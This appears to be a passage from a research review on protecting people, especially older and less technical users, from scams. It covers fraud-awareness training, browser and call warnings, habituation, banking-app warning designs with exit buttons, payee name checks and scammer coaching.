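People seem to retain what they learn in training for weeks, but the evidence that they retain it longer is poor. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which scores on security quizzes fell back to their original level after four or five months, and another in which the gain disappeared after one month. In their own data, hospital staff who had finished the compulsory annual course within the past month clicked on phishing links about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year before, so the course either wore off very quickly or never worked.

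A 15-minute game about scams did somewhat better. In *ShieldUp!*, Roy, G and Mukherjee (2025) randomly assigned 3,000 people in India to play it, to watch and read standard advice, or to play an unrelated game. The scam game shows players weakened versions of tricks, such as false urgency or a small request that grows, then explains them. The researchers tested people on both scams and honest offers so they could distinguish better judgement from greater suspicion. The players' improvement in spotting scams lasted at least 21 days.

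The best evidence on training older people comes from a trial of letters warning about fraud. Most victims of mass-mailing fraud are over 50, and the risk of falling for it again rises with age, according to NAPSA (2025), the US association for adult protective services. *A Fraud Awareness Mail Campaign Significantly Reduces Rates of Revictimization* (DeLiema, Brannock and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial with the US Postal Inspection Service, which investigates mail crime. One group of known older victims received a letter saying they had paid a scammer and explaining how to spot other mail scams. A second group received the letter and five further mailings, two weeks apart. A control group received nothing.

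To measure what people did, inspectors spent four months collecting the return addresses on mail that victims had sent to scammers and matching them to the addresses in the trial. One letter reduced repeat victimisation by 8.6%, and the full series reduced it by 22.4%. Langton, DeLiema and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Calling all fraud fighters!* that almost one in five Americans falls for a mass-marketing scam each year, so even an effect of this size could prevent a lot of fraud.

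But for every 100 people who would have paid again without any letters, about 78 still paid after receiving all six. The mailings took up more than half of the four months, so the trial provides little evidence about what happens once the reminders stop. It also could not count money the same people sent by phone or bank transfer. Unlike someone on a distress call, a person replying to a fake lottery has time to reread the letter.

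### Who takes part

The letters needed no device or password and reached people who had never signed up for anything, so they suit people with low technical literacy much better than most training does. By contrast, the University at Buffalo's *Adult Consent to Participate in a Research Study* (2026) describes a trial of an online scam course for 200 to 250 older adults. They must volunteer, complete the course and its tests in up to two hours, and agree separately to a phone interview six weeks later. People who find websites confusing are unlikely to volunteer, so we would learn little about them even if the results were excellent.

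Low take-up limits a course just as it limits an opt-in fraud filter. The interactive email lesson raised the share of scams that participants rejected by 11 percentage points. If 5% of older people took a course that worked as well, the gain across all older people would be about half a point, and it would shrink as people forgot what they had learned.

Organisers can offer training in places likely victims already visit. *The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors*, a study of known fraud victims, found that people who bought lottery tickets fell victim more often, and suggests offering fraud education in the shops that sell the tickets. That would reach people who would never attend a class, though nobody seems to have tested it.

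### What to teach

Education can help people resist scams that bank and phone company safeguards miss. A bank's payment check can't stop someone from handing cash to a courier, and a call filter can't block a letter, but a person who has learned never to pay in a hurry can apply that rule however the request arrives or the money is paid. Education also leaves people free to decide what to do with their money.

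Training, like a code word, only helps if people remember it under pressure. Participants in the email and chat experiments were told to look for fraud, and none of these trials tested whether people could use their training while a scammer coached them by phone. A warning shown at the moment of danger at least doesn't rely on people remembering what they learned.

Bringing everyone up to the level of an ordinary office worker would not be enough either. The hospital staff used email every day and had compulsory security training, yet 56% clicked on at least one fake email in eight months.

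Training probably has the best chance of working when it teaches an action instead of a judgement. Ringing back on a known number requires no skill at spotting fakes, and being too suspicious does little harm because an honest caller loses only a few minutes. The university lessons that explained how to report an email offer some support for this approach, but dealing with an email is much easier than hanging up on a caller who sounds like a crying daughter.

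## When do people heed security warnings?

A warning, unlike a lesson, can tell people what to do at the moment of danger. Much of what researchers know about warnings comes from web browsers, which warn people when they try to open a dangerous website.

A warning protects people only if they notice it, understand it, believe it and act on it. Modest losses at each of these four stages add up. In an invented example where 90% of people get through each stage, about 66% end up protected (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If only half of a less technical group understood the warning and the other rates stayed at 90%, about 36% of that group would be protected.

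Someone with little technical knowledge can fail at any stage of responding to a warning. They may not know that a small padlock beside a web address means anything, or what a "certificate" is. They may believe the warning but not know how to close the page. But they can also skip the stage of understanding the warning and still be protected if the safe choice is the easy one, for example if the largest button takes them away from the site.

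### Noticing and understanding

Passive warnings often fail at the first stage. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes an experiment in which 60 people who thought they were in a shopping study received fake emails from shops. Of those who followed the links and saw a passive warning in Internet Explorer, 90% fell for the fake site. Internet Explorer's active warning cut this to 45%, and Firefox's cut it to zero. Interrupting people clearly helps, but the gap between the two active warnings suggests that their design matters too.

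The padlock is a passive indicator, and people misread it even when they look at it. Pakianathan, Siddharth and colleagues (2024), in *SSL?! What on earth is that?*, showed 18 adults under 65 and 12 over 65 phone mock-ups of a bank's website and a government website. They told participants that one of the two might be fake and prompted them to open the security details behind the padlock. Nobody, including a software developer and a technology consultant, identified the fake, which had a slightly different web address. Random guesses would have been right about half the time, so most participants presumably thought both sites were genuine.

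The younger group relied more on the padlock and wrongly took it as a sign that a site was genuine. The padlock shows only that the connection is private, and criminals can get one for a fake site. The older group knew less about the padlock, and one member thought it was there to block websites. They more often judged a site by its appearance, which worked no better.

The older participants found these indicators less usable than the younger ones did. On a scale from 0 to 100, where anything below 51 counts as "awful", the older group gave them 29 and the younger group 45. The older participants were keener on technology than the researchers had expected, so other people their age might well find the indicators even harder to use.

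Symbols can confuse young people as well. In *Are You Going to Answer That?*, Sherman, Bowers and colleagues (2020) showed possible spam-call warnings to 18 people aged 21 to 32. One thought an open padlock and a closed one both meant "secure", and another took a sad face to mean poor reception. When a sad face, a thumbs-down or a prohibition sign appeared beside the word "Mom", a few thought it meant they were on bad terms with their mother. Plain words such as "This call is probably a scam" avoid this problem, at least for people who can read the language.

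### What people did with 25 million warnings

Akhawe and Felt also measured how people responded to 25.4 million real warnings that Firefox and Chrome showed in mid-2013 to users who had agreed to share usage data. All were full-page, active warnings that the user could bypass. Malware warnings were for sites that could infect the computer, and phishing warnings were for sites that trick people into giving away passwords. Certificate warnings appeared when the browser could not confirm a site's identity. In such cases someone may be intercepting the connection, but often the site's owner has made a mistake.

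The table gives clickthrough rates, with a breakdown by operating system.

| Warning | All users | Windows | Mac | Linux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox malware | 7.2% | 7.1% | 11.2% | 18.2% |
| Firefox phishing | 9.1% | 8.9% | 12.5% | 34.8% |
| Firefox certificate | 33.0% | 32.5% | 39.3% | 58.7% |
| Chrome malware | 23.2% | 23.5% | 16.6% | 13.9% |
| Chrome phishing | 18.0% | 17.9% | 17.0% | 31.0% |
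| Chrome certificate | 70.2% | 71.1% | 68.8% | 64.2% |

Most people heeded five of the six warnings, a much better result than laboratory studies had suggested. In two of those studies, 55% to 80% of participants clicked through certificate warnings much like Firefox's. But in one of the two, more than 40% of participants said being in the laboratory had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

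Part of the gap between Chrome's 70% click-through rate for certificate warnings and Firefox's lower rate may come from how often each browser showed them. Firefox remembered when a user had accepted a site and did not warn about it again, while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. Suppose someone leaves one suspicious site and visits another nine times. In Firefox they see two warnings and click through one, a rate of 50%. In Chrome the same behavior produces ten warnings and nine click-throughs, a rate of 90%. Some of the clicks in Chrome's 70% were also sensible, because certificate warnings are often false alarms, whereas malware and phishing warnings are very rarely wrong, so clicking through one is nearly always a mistake.

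The study also gives designers reason to doubt the common idea that extra clicks deter people. Bypassing a malware or phishing warning took two clicks in Chrome and one in Firefox, yet Firefox users clicked through less often. Bypassing Firefox's certificate warning took three clicks, and 84% of the people who made the first two also made the third. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once and then click as often as necessary.

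Few users look for an explanation of a security warning. They pressed "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of Chrome's certificate warnings, and nobody opened Firefox's "Technical Details". Among people who clicked through Chrome's certificate warning, 47% decided within a second and a half, which is enough time to read perhaps six words. What the least technical users most need to know therefore has to fit in those few words.

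### Are technical users safer?

Technical users clicked through some warnings more often than other users did, but not all. Users of Linux, an operating system popular with programmers, had the highest clickthrough rate for four of the six warnings and the lowest for the other two, Chrome's malware and certificate warnings. The difference was largest for Firefox's phishing warning, where the rate was 35% on Linux and 9% on Windows. Linux attracts less malware, which might justify ignoring a malware warning, but it doesn't protect against phishing. The Linux rate for Firefox's certificate warning is based on only 58 warnings.

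Results were also mixed for people who used experimental versions of the browsers, intended for developers and enthusiasts. They clicked through 55% of Chrome's malware warnings, compared with 23% for users of the standard version, but clicked through Firefox's malware warnings at the same rate as everyone else. Akhawe and Felt assumed, without testing it, that these users were more skilled. They suggest that skilled people may feel more confident that their computers are safe, be more curious about a blocked site, or find warnings patronising.

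For a full-page warning with an obvious way out, the hardest user to protect may be someone with considerable technical skill who is sure the warning doesn't apply to them. Explaining malware more simply would not help that person. The data don't show how the least technical people behave, because the browsers recorded neither age nor technical skill, and "Windows users" includes almost everyone, from systems engineers to people who have never changed a setting. In a small interview study that Akhawe and Felt cite, novices said they would click through a certificate warning on a bank's website, while advanced users said they would not. Low technical literacy may therefore matter more when the danger is hard to picture.

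Doing whatever an alarming screen says can also be dangerous. The fake "Microsoft Help Desk" message that led one older consumer to wire money to a criminal was a pop-up warning. If someone cannot tell a browser's own warning from a web page that imitates one, obeying warnings more readily protects them from real threats but also makes them easier to scam. Designers can reduce this risk by never putting a phone number in a real warning, so that people can learn that any warning with one is fake.

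### Why people don't believe a warning

People are more likely to ignore a warning about a website they know. In *Your Reputation Precedes You*, Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues (2014) analysed nearly 3.9 million Chrome malware warnings. Users clicked through 25.4% of warnings about sites they had visited before and 13.1% of warnings about sites they had not. In a follow-up survey, people said that a well-known site was unlikely to contain malware and that the warning was probably a mistake. They did not seem to realise that criminals can break into a reputable site and use it to spread malware.

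This is a problem for fraud prevention, because impersonators deliberately exploit the trust people have in their bank or their daughter. A warning then has to outweigh years of good experience with the real bank or daughter.

Familiarity is only one of many reasons people heed or ignore security warnings. Reeder, Felt and colleagues (2018), in *An experience sampling study of user reactions to browser warnings*, surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users about real warnings as they encountered them, and found that their reasons depended on the situation. No single failure, such as habituation, explained most of the bad decisions, and the researchers concluded that designers would have to correct many small misunderstandings one at a time.

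### How quickly people stop paying attention

People nevertheless stop examining a warning once they recognise how it looks, and this habituation starts early. Brain scans by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, showed that activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time a person saw a warning.

In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) tested whether this changes behaviour. For three weeks, participants downloaded and rated three phone apps each weekday. Before each installation, a screen listed the permissions the app requested, and about a third of the apps requested something risky. Heeding the warning meant cancelling the installation and choosing another app. The analysis covered 102 people, who saw just under five of these screens a day.

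At the start, people rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, people who always saw the same warning design rejected 55%, while those whose warning kept changing its appearance rejected 76%. The changes included turning red, adding a symbol and jiggling as the warning appeared.

In the researchers' statistical model, each unchanging warning lowers the odds that a person will heed the next one by about 2.7%. These small reductions compound. The odds start at about 8 to 1 in favour of heeding and fall to 8 × 0.973⁷¹, or about 1.2 to 1, after 71 warnings, roughly the number an average participant saw. That is a 54% chance of heeding, very close to the group's actual rate.

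Some of this decline may be due to learning, because nothing bad happened to anyone who installed a risky app. But that was true for both groups, so it doesn't explain why the decline was smaller for the changing warning. A day without warnings restored some attention, so the easiest remedy for habituation may be to show fewer warnings.

Habituation probably dominates this experiment but not the browser survey because most people see browser warnings only occasionally. Varying the design could backfire with less technical users. Someone who has learned to recognise their bank's genuine warning may distrust it when it changes colour, or may come to accept any flashing box as genuine. Vance and colleagues did not test for either effect.

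### Warnings on incoming calls

A phone can show a warning while it rings, which gives people only a few seconds to decide. Sherman and colleagues tested this on 34 people aged 20 to 32, recruited through a university. Each person responded to mock calls from six numbers, two of which belonged to people they regularly spoke to. The screen showed either no warning or one of four warning designs.

People answered 56% of the calls without a warning and 13% with a red spam label like those in existing apps. This is a fall of 43 percentage points, or about three quarters, though the paper describes it as a 43% decrease. With a second spam warning, which filled the screen with yellow and red, they answered 25%.

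| Calls answered | Unknown numbers | Known numbers |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 35% | 100% |
| Red spam label | 3% | 34% |
| Full-screen spam warning | 5% | 65% |

The warnings worked almost perfectly for unknown numbers. But criminals can fake a caller's number, and these young people still answered between a third and two thirds of the calls that seemed to come from someone they knew. In the earlier group discussions, nine of the 17 people who noticed a spam warning on a call from "Mom" would have answered anyway. "I'll always take her call", one said. By one account, the call that deceived Sharon Brightwell showed her daughter's number, so a spam label might not have stopped her from answering.

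People seem more likely to heed a spam warning when the call screen doesn't show the caller's name. In *I used to live in Florida*, Munyaka, Delgado and colleagues (2024) asked 143 people in an online survey how they would respond to different call screens. Only 9% said they would answer a call marked "Spam" with no name, compared with 25% when a name was shown. Some participants in the wider project did not see why a call from a contact they recognised could be spam. One woman had answered spam calls that showed her husband's number, and asked how she was supposed to know they were spam.

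False alarms did less damage than expected in a two-week study in which 27 people received mock calls. Half of the "Potential Spam" labels were wrong, and participants learned after each call whether it had been spam, yet they did not become significantly more likely to answer calls with that label. But each participant received only about six such calls, far fewer than the warnings in the app experiment. The result might be different if a phone wrongly labeled a clinic's number every week for a year.

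### Warnings for people who cannot see the screen

Blind people may miss visual spam labels. Nine of the ten visually impaired people whom Munyaka and colleagues interviewed had never encountered an audible spam warning. In the survey, 32% of visually impaired respondents would answer a call marked "Potential Spam", compared with 9% of sighted respondents. This comparison is shaky because only one of the 31 visually impaired respondents was blind, and the group was more likely to consider a "Verified" call almost certainly spam (26%) than a call marked "Spam" (13%). Either the labels meant very little to them or some answered carelessly.

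Spoken warnings would avoid the screen. Sharevski and colleagues phoned 36 legally blind and 36 sighted people without telling them the call was part of the study. Each call played one of two recorded scams, about a lower interest rate or a legal problem with the person's Social Security number, and asked the listener to press 1. A third of the calls had no warning, a third began with a short warning, and a third began with a longer one that also explained the trick.

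Only two people pressed 1, and both had heard the longer warning. One had trouble with a screen reader, the software that reads a phone's display aloud, and the other wanted to waste the scammer's time. The paper's title claims that users "really do heed" such warnings, and 17 people did hang up after hearing a warning. But nobody in the group without a warning pressed 1 either, so the experiment cannot show that the warnings stopped anyone from doing so. It also provides little evidence about older people, since only eight of the 72 people were 60 or over.

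The trial runs were more useful to designers. The researchers first considered telling people to press a key to end the call, but testers thought listeners might mistake this for part of the scam. The researchers instead used an instruction to hang up, spoken in a male voice when the scammer's was female, and the reverse. Some participants also wanted a distinctive tone before the warning. Without a screen, listeners can distinguish the phone's warning from the scammer only by sound.

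### When the scammer can answer back

A browser's full-page warning covers the dangerous site, but a scammer on the phone can keep talking and try to discredit a warning. *SCRIPTMIND*, a study from South Korea by Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a fake prosecutor who responds to a scam alert by producing forged court documents. A caller can also explain a warning away before it appears, much as Brightwell's caller gave her a reason not to tell the bank what the money was for.

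Researchers have begun to test warnings during scam calls. *It Warned Me Just at the Right Moment* (2025) argues that such a warning can interrupt the scammer's pressure before the victim does something irreversible. Kim and colleagues played 98 people a recorded scam call in which a fake prosecutor accuses the listener of involvement in a crime. One group received no warning, and another received a single alert when the caller asked for financial information. At every stage of the call, a third group saw an AI's prediction of what the caller would say next. The table shows how suspicious people were at the last three stages, with higher scores meaning more suspicion.

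| Group | Caller sets up a recorded "investigation" | Caller asks for financial information | Caller issues a summons |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 4.13 | 5.23 | 4.43 |
| Single alert | 3.87 | 6.00 | 5.63 |
| AI predictions throughout | 4.63 | 6.27 | 5.73 |

The official-sounding procedure seems to have reassured people, since all three groups were less suspicious at that point than at the start of the call. The request for financial information then raised suspicion in every group, but about twice as much in the group with the single alert as in the group with no warning. By the end, the continuous predictions had hardly any advantage over one well-timed alert. If that result holds, phones could warn people sparingly, which would also limit habituation.

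The experiment was still much easier than a real scam call. The researchers had told everyone that the caller might be a scammer, and the recording could not react when a listener became doubtful. They also measured suspicion, but a suspicious person may still stay on the line out of fear, especially if the caller threatens them with arrest. None of these studies measured how many people heed a warning while a live scammer tells them to ignore it. This gap also matters for warnings inside payment apps.

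Other people's advice can also make a warning more effective. In February 2013, a compromised advertising network set off Chrome's malware warnings on popular sites such as YouTube, and news outlets told readers to heed them. Almuhimedi and colleagues report that users clicked through 8% of warnings that day, down from 15%. The drop is striking because people are normally more likely to ignore a warning about a site they know, but the researchers cannot be sure the news coverage caused it.

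Many older people already ask someone they trust whether something online is safe. In Pakianathan and colleagues' study, older participants were much more willing than younger ones to ask family or friends about a website's safety, with ratings of 4.1 and 2.4 out of 5 respectively. *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (2025) reports group discussions with 37 people aged 70 to 94, many of whom already contacted a trusted relative to check suspicious messages. This habit protects them as long as they can reach that relative. During a technical-support scam, the scammer is the one on hand to explain a confusing message, and can say that a red warning screen is part of the repair.

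## What should a banking app show someone about to pay a scammer?

A bank can still interrupt a transfer to a scammer on the screen where the customer confirms the payment. By then, the bank knows the amount, the receiving account and whether the customer has paid that account before. But the scammer may be on the phone at that moment, telling the customer to press "continue".

Much of the evidence on what to show comes from one British experiment. In *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era*, Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca (2023) asked people to make or cancel three payments in a simulated banking app, one of which was a scam. The Open Banking Implementation Entity, a standards body funded by Britain's nine largest current-account providers, paid for the study.

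### Three payments and eight apps

The payments were to settle an invoice for a new kitchen, buy a laptop on Facebook Marketplace and pay an overdue tax bill. Each came with evidence such as an email. The researchers chose at random which one would be a scam and planted clues in it, such as awkward wording or a sender's address that did not fit.

Participants earned half the value of any genuine payment they made and lost the full value of a fraudulent one. They lost nothing for cancelling a scam payment but were penalised for cancelling a genuine one. At the end, every £1,000 in the game became £1 in real money, and nobody could finish below zero.

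These rules sometimes gave people a strong reason to pay. Open Banking's *Using behavioral insights and experimentation to prevent APP fraud* (2021), a preliminary report on the same experiment, reproduces the fake tax demand. It was for £1,345.90, and the penalty for not paying a genuine one was £5,000. If p is the chance that the demand is fake, and we ignore the floor at zero, paying is the better bet when:

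673 × (1 − p) − 1,346 × p > −5,000 × (1 − p)

This is true for any p below about 81%, so a player who cared only about the money should have paid unless fairly sure of fraud. Real tax scams also make refusal look more dangerous than payment. Yet only 17% of people using the ordinary app paid the fake demand, perhaps because the £5,000 at stake was really worth only £5.

The eight versions of the app covered every combination of three features. The ordinary app copied an app from the bank Santander, including its standard warnings. "Risk-based" versions asked extra questions about the payment and showed warnings mainly when they rated it as risky. Some versions added exit buttons to cancel, save for later or call the bank. Some added text about the money the customer could lose and appeals to what other people do.

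The table shows what the 8,958 people who completed all three payments did.

| Version of the app | Paid the scam | Genuine payments made |
|---|---|---|
| Standard warnings | 22% | 57% |
| Standard warnings, loss text | 18% | 51% |
| Standard warnings, exit buttons | 10% | 43% |
| Standard warnings, loss text, exit buttons | 8% | 37% |
| Risk-based warnings | 23% | 65% |
| Risk-based warnings, loss text | 22% | 67% |
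| Risk-based warnings, exit buttons | 4% | 50% |
| Risk-based warnings, loss text, exit buttons | 6% | 49% |

### Why the exit buttons worked

Exit buttons reduced fraud far more than any information the app showed about fraud. Risk-based warnings alone did not reduce it, but combined with exit buttons they cut it from 22% to 4%. Genuine payments also fell, from 57% to 50%.

As in the training experiments, sensitivity, or d′, can separate better judgement from greater suspicion. It is 0.95 for the ordinary app and 0.94 with loss text, so the text only made people more reluctant to pay anybody. Exit buttons raise it to 1.11 with standard warnings and to 1.75 with risk-based ones. With risk-based warnings, the app does some of the spotting, so the last gain doesn't mean people became better at spotting scams themselves. Someone with low technical literacy needs that help.

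The 4% figure also depends on the app catching every scam. The researchers made half of the risk-based apps raise false alarms on genuine payments, which did not affect fraud but reduced genuine payments by about 3 percentage points. But none of the risk-based apps ever rated a scam as safe, whereas a real bank's system misses some. If it missed half, and people paid those scams as often as users of the ordinary app did, 13% would pay the scammer instead of 4%.

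Akesson and colleagues suggest that people need a reminder that they can cancel, and an easy way to do it, more than they need further information about fraud. Their survey gives this some support. Among users of the ordinary app, 83% agreed that cancelling was easy, compared with 92% of those who had risk-based warnings and exit buttons. Most people could evidently find the way out already, so the buttons may have worked mainly by making cancellation seem normal. But the experiment added all three buttons together, so we can't tell whether "cancel", "save for later" or "call the bank" had the most effect.

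The loss text's effect faded quickly. The text cut the share of users who paid the scammer from 27% to 19% when the scam came first, but when the scam came third, 18% paid with or without it. Habituation could explain this, but users of the ordinary app also grew warier with practice, so there were fewer scam payments for the text to prevent. Exit buttons with risk-based warnings remained effective, cutting the share who paid from 27% to 5% when the scam came first and from 18% to 1% when it came third.

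Loss text also made almost no difference to how people responded to the fake tax demand. The researchers suggest that people who fear the law worry less about losing money. The difference between scams could be due to chance, but the idea is worth testing because a parent who thinks their child is in jail is not thinking about losing money either.

### What happened with older participants

In this experiment, 22% of people aged 55 and over paid the scammer when using the ordinary app, a rate similar to that of the younger groups. They responded best to the exit buttons.

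| | Aged 18–34 | Aged 35–54 | Aged 55 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Paid the scam** | | | |
| Standard warnings | 24% | 20% | 22% |
| Standard warnings, exit buttons | 12% | 9% | 6% |
| Risk-based warnings, exit buttons | 5% | 4% | 2% |
| **Genuine payments made** | | | |
| Standard warnings | 66% | 55% | 46% |
| Standard warnings, exit buttons | 50% | 42% | 31% |
| Risk-based warnings, exit buttons | 58% | 50% | 38% |

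The results in the lower half of the table are less encouraging, because older participants cancelled more than half of their genuine payments even with the ordinary app, and more than two thirds once it had exit buttons. They were much more cautious than younger participants but hardly any better at telling genuine payments from fraudulent ones. Across all versions of the app, after adjusting for gender and income, people aged 65 and over were 23 percentage points less likely than those aged 18 to 24 to make a genuine payment, but only 3 points less likely to make a fraudulent one.

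Blanket warnings may discourage genuine payments, particularly by older customers. Switching from standard to risk-based warnings raised genuine payments from 46% to 61% among people aged 55 and over, but by only 2 points among those under 35.

Akesson and colleagues suggest that older people abandon payments because they are less familiar with technology. They did not measure technical literacy, but they did split the sample by how often people used banking apps and, separately, banking websites. The labels on the two splits do not match the paper's description of its participants and may be swapped. On one split, infrequent users made 52% of genuine payments and frequent users made 58%. On the other, infrequent users made 58% and frequent users made 56%. Whichever split is which, these differences are far too small to account for the 20-point gap between the youngest and oldest groups in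 the table.

Infrequent users were also not clearly more vulnerable than frequent users. With the ordinary app, they paid the scammer 23% of the time on one split and 18% on the other, compared with 22% and 26% for frequent users. The app with risk-based warnings and exit buttons reduced the rate to 3% or 4% in every group. This is the study's most hopeful result for anyone designing for people with low technical literacy, though using online banking less than once a week is a poor proxy for not understanding it.

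### The people and pressures the experiment left out

The study probably did not include the users with the least technical literacy. Its participants came from two online research panels, Panelbase and Prolific, so all of them could find, open and finish a web survey. Nearly 90% answered at least four of the five comprehension questions about the rules correctly. Only 10% were 65 or over, well below that group's share of British adults. The researchers recruited 15,888 people, and if those who found the app confusing were more likely to drop out, the results underrepresent them.

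The task was also easier than real banking because the app had already filled in the payment details. Of the people who used the ordinary app, 89% said they had read its text and warnings. That is hard to reconcile with the browser users who dismissed a certificate warning within a second and a half.

The instructions told everyone that some payments might not be legitimate, which presumably explains why users of the ordinary app cancelled 43% of genuine payments, a rate too high for a real bank to sustain. The researchers accept that this may have led them to overstate the harm to genuine payments. That harm still needs monitoring because real scams are rare. If one payment in a thousand were a scam, the experiment's percentages would mean 180 scams prevented and about 70,000 genuine payments abandoned in every million payments.

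Most importantly, the study had no scammer to tell participants to hurry, explain away the warning or forbid them to press the button. The researchers chose scams they could recreate online without phone calls, which excludes the distress call and most of what makes it effective.

There is little independent support for combining risk-based warnings with prominent exits. Axiom Economics' *Using Behavioural Economics to Understand and Prevent Authorised Push Payments Fraud* (2025), which reviews the wider literature for Britain's payments regulator, also favours this combination. But John Gathergood, one of the three experimenters, was the researcher behind that review, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Using behavioural economics to understand and prevent authorised push payments fraud*. The Lending Standards Board, which oversaw British banks' voluntary code on these scams, preferred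 the same combination, according to Financial Institutions News' *LSB looks at APP scam prevention*, but it may have been relying on the same experiment.

Axiom Economics also gives two reasons to expect smaller effects in real life. Behavioural nudges have sometimes had little impact outside the original study, and people who have reached the payment stage may be committed to the purchase and keen to finish it.

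*Experimental evidence on Educational Tips and Warnings within a Digital Payment App* (Gulesci, 2024) is a registered plan for a second trial, which would test 3,000 people in Ireland with a simulated app. Each group would see either general tips about fraud, tips about the particular scam, a visual warning or nothing extra. The trial was due to end in May 2025, but the registry shows no results. None of the versions adds exit buttons, so the trial would not settle whether the British finding holds.

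### Checking the recipient's name

British banking apps already include one check, Confirmation of Payee, that needs no judgement about the story behind a payment. The customer enters the recipient's name, and the bank checks whether it matches the name on the receiving account. The check now covers around 99% of payments through Faster Payments, Britain's main system for instant transfers, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), written for the payments regulator.

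The name check works much better against some scams than others. Suppose a criminal breaks into a builder's email and sends a customer new bank details. The customer enters the builder's name, but the account belongs to somebody else, so the app reports a mismatch. But someone buying a laptop that does not exist enters the name the seller gave, which may match the name on the account.

Akesson and colleagues reproduce industry figures from 2020 in which scams that divert a payment or impersonate someone made up about 22% of cases but 65% of losses. Fake purchases made up 64% of cases and only 13% of losses. The check is therefore aimed at the more expensive frauds, but it can prevent far less than 65% of losses, because a caller posing as the bank can say that the "safe account" is in a colleague's name and that the customer should expect a mismatch.

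Evidence on the check's effect is limited. In *Authorised Payment Fraud*, Jones, Kraft and Subramaniam (2026) report early British data suggesting that it reduced certain frauds at the banks that adopted it first. They found little evidence about fraud across the whole system, and warn that criminals may move to banks that do not take part.

Where the check appears may matter too. In a second experiment, Open Banking had people start a payment in a separate payment app and approve it in their banking app. When the banking app showed both the name check and the fraud warning, 20% paid the scammer. When the payment app showed both, about 21% did. When the payment app showed the name check and the banking app showed the warning, 26% did. These are preliminary results from 1,478 people, about half the planned number, but they suggest keeping the two messages together so that customers don't have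 to connect them across apps.

### What "abandoned payments" can tell us

Banks have far more data than any experiment, but what they publish is hard to interpret. In March 2023, National Australia Bank (NAB) introduced alerts for payments that look out of character or otherwise suspicious. NAB (2024) reported that in the first 15 months, customers abandoned more than A$100 million of payments after seeing an alert. NAB's *Scam warnings drive almost $50million in abandoned payments* (2025) reported A$48.5 million for November and December 2024 alone.

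The bank does not say how much of this money would have gone to criminals, so the total could be misleading. If alerts appeared on 1,000 payments of equal size, 50 of them scams, and customers abandoned 60% of the scams and 10% of the genuine payments, they would abandon 30 scams and 95 genuine payments. The bank could truthfully advertise all 125 as payments abandoned after an alert.

There is also no control group of customers who made similar payments without an alert. Some people would have changed their minds anyway, and others may have paid the same scammer later or from another bank. The monthly total was more than three times higher at the end of 2024 than in the first 15 months. NAB points out that criminals are busy in the Christmas shopping season, but legitimate shopping also increases then, and we would expect both to lead to more abandoned payments.

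NAB also reports that customers' scam losses fell by about 17% between October 2023 and March 2024 compared with a year earlier, while reports of scams rose by about 10%. This is better evidence that something worked, but the bank had also blocked some payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and stopped putting links in its text messages, so we can't attribute the whole drop in losses to the alerts.

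A bank could learn much more, without leaving anyone unprotected, by showing one of two alert designs at random on suspicious payments. It could then compare how many customers later reported fraud and how many made the same payment again the next day. Akesson and colleagues point out that a real-world test might need many millions of payments, though a large bank processes that many. Frontier Economics found that some British firms already test different warnings by type of scam and size of payment. But firms did not supply comparable figures on how many genuine payments they interrupt, so nobody can yet say how much their warnings disrupt honest customers.

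### When the victim misleads the bank

Many apps ask what a payment is for and show a warning based on the answer. This works if the customer tells the truth. A scammer who knows the questions can tell the customer in advance to say that the payment is for a friend, that they have met the seller, or that nobody asked them to make it. Sharon Brightwell's caller coached her in much the same way before she withdrew the cash.

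A customer coached by a scammer may lie to the bank without feeling that they are doing anything wrong. If they believe a corrupt bank employee is stealing from their account, they will think the lie protects their money. A customer who believes their daughter is in jail may see the bank's question as an obstacle to helping her.

UK Finance, the British banking trade body, has published an argument that fixed warning messages no longer work because fraudsters coach their victims in advance. There seem to be no published figures on how many victims give their bank a false reason for the payment, but a bank could estimate this from its own records by comparing the reason each victim first gave with what they said after discovering the fraud.

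False answers especially weaken risk-based warnings, which did best in the experiment. Suppose a bank's questions identify 80% of scams when customers answer honestly. If scammers coach half of all victims to give a harmless reason for the payment, the questions identify only 40%. The other 60% of victims see no warning, whereas a crude app that warned everyone would have shown them one. None of the participants had a reason to lie, so the experiment could not reveal this weakness.

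The remedy is to judge risk from information the customer does not have to report. A bank can see whether the customer has paid an account before and whether the amount is unusual. British firms increasingly buy outside data on receiving accounts, and some analyse how customers handle their devices for signs that somebody is directing them. Jones and colleagues describe a tool that lets a bank check whether the customer is on the phone, whether the call was incoming and how long it has lasted. They report that this makes risk assessments significantly more accurate. The tool would presumably miss a scammer who calls the victim's landline while the victim pays on a mobile, which may be common among older customers.

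Some banks also judge risk by who the customer is. One firm told Frontier Economics that it concentrates on "those not very tech savvy, the elderly with a lot of balance". But of these traits, a bank has only age and balance on file, so it will miss younger customers who barely understand the app.

### A screen for a risky payment

The evidence favours interrupting only payments that look risky in the bank's own data. The bank can also use customers' answers to assess the risk, but a reassuring answer alone should not switch off a warning. If the recipient's name does not match the account, the app should say so on the same screen as the warning, in words such as "This account does not belong to Smith Builders".

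The exit buttons should be the most prominent things on the screen, and easy to find by touch or with a screen reader. "Save for later" should appear next to "cancel" because it lets a doubtful customer stop without having to decide that the caller is lying. Text about losing money can be short or absent, because in the experiment it added nothing once the app had risk-based warnings and exit buttons.

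A warning about the scammer's coaching may work better, such as "If someone told you what to say to us, they are a scammer." A customer who has just lied on instruction would recognise the situation without knowing anything about technology. Nobody appears to have tested such a warning in a controlled trial, and a scammer who hears about it will prepare an answer to it too.

The "call the bank" button should dial the bank directly, because a genuine warning should never display a phone number. The button is most useful when a caller claims to be the bank, because it connects the customer to the real one, though the customer must still be willing to end that call.

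## Does an enforced delay break a scammer's hold?

A "save for later" button gives people time to think only if they press it. Britain and Singapore have rules that can impose a delay, India has considered one, and Google has built two delays into Android, its phone operating system.

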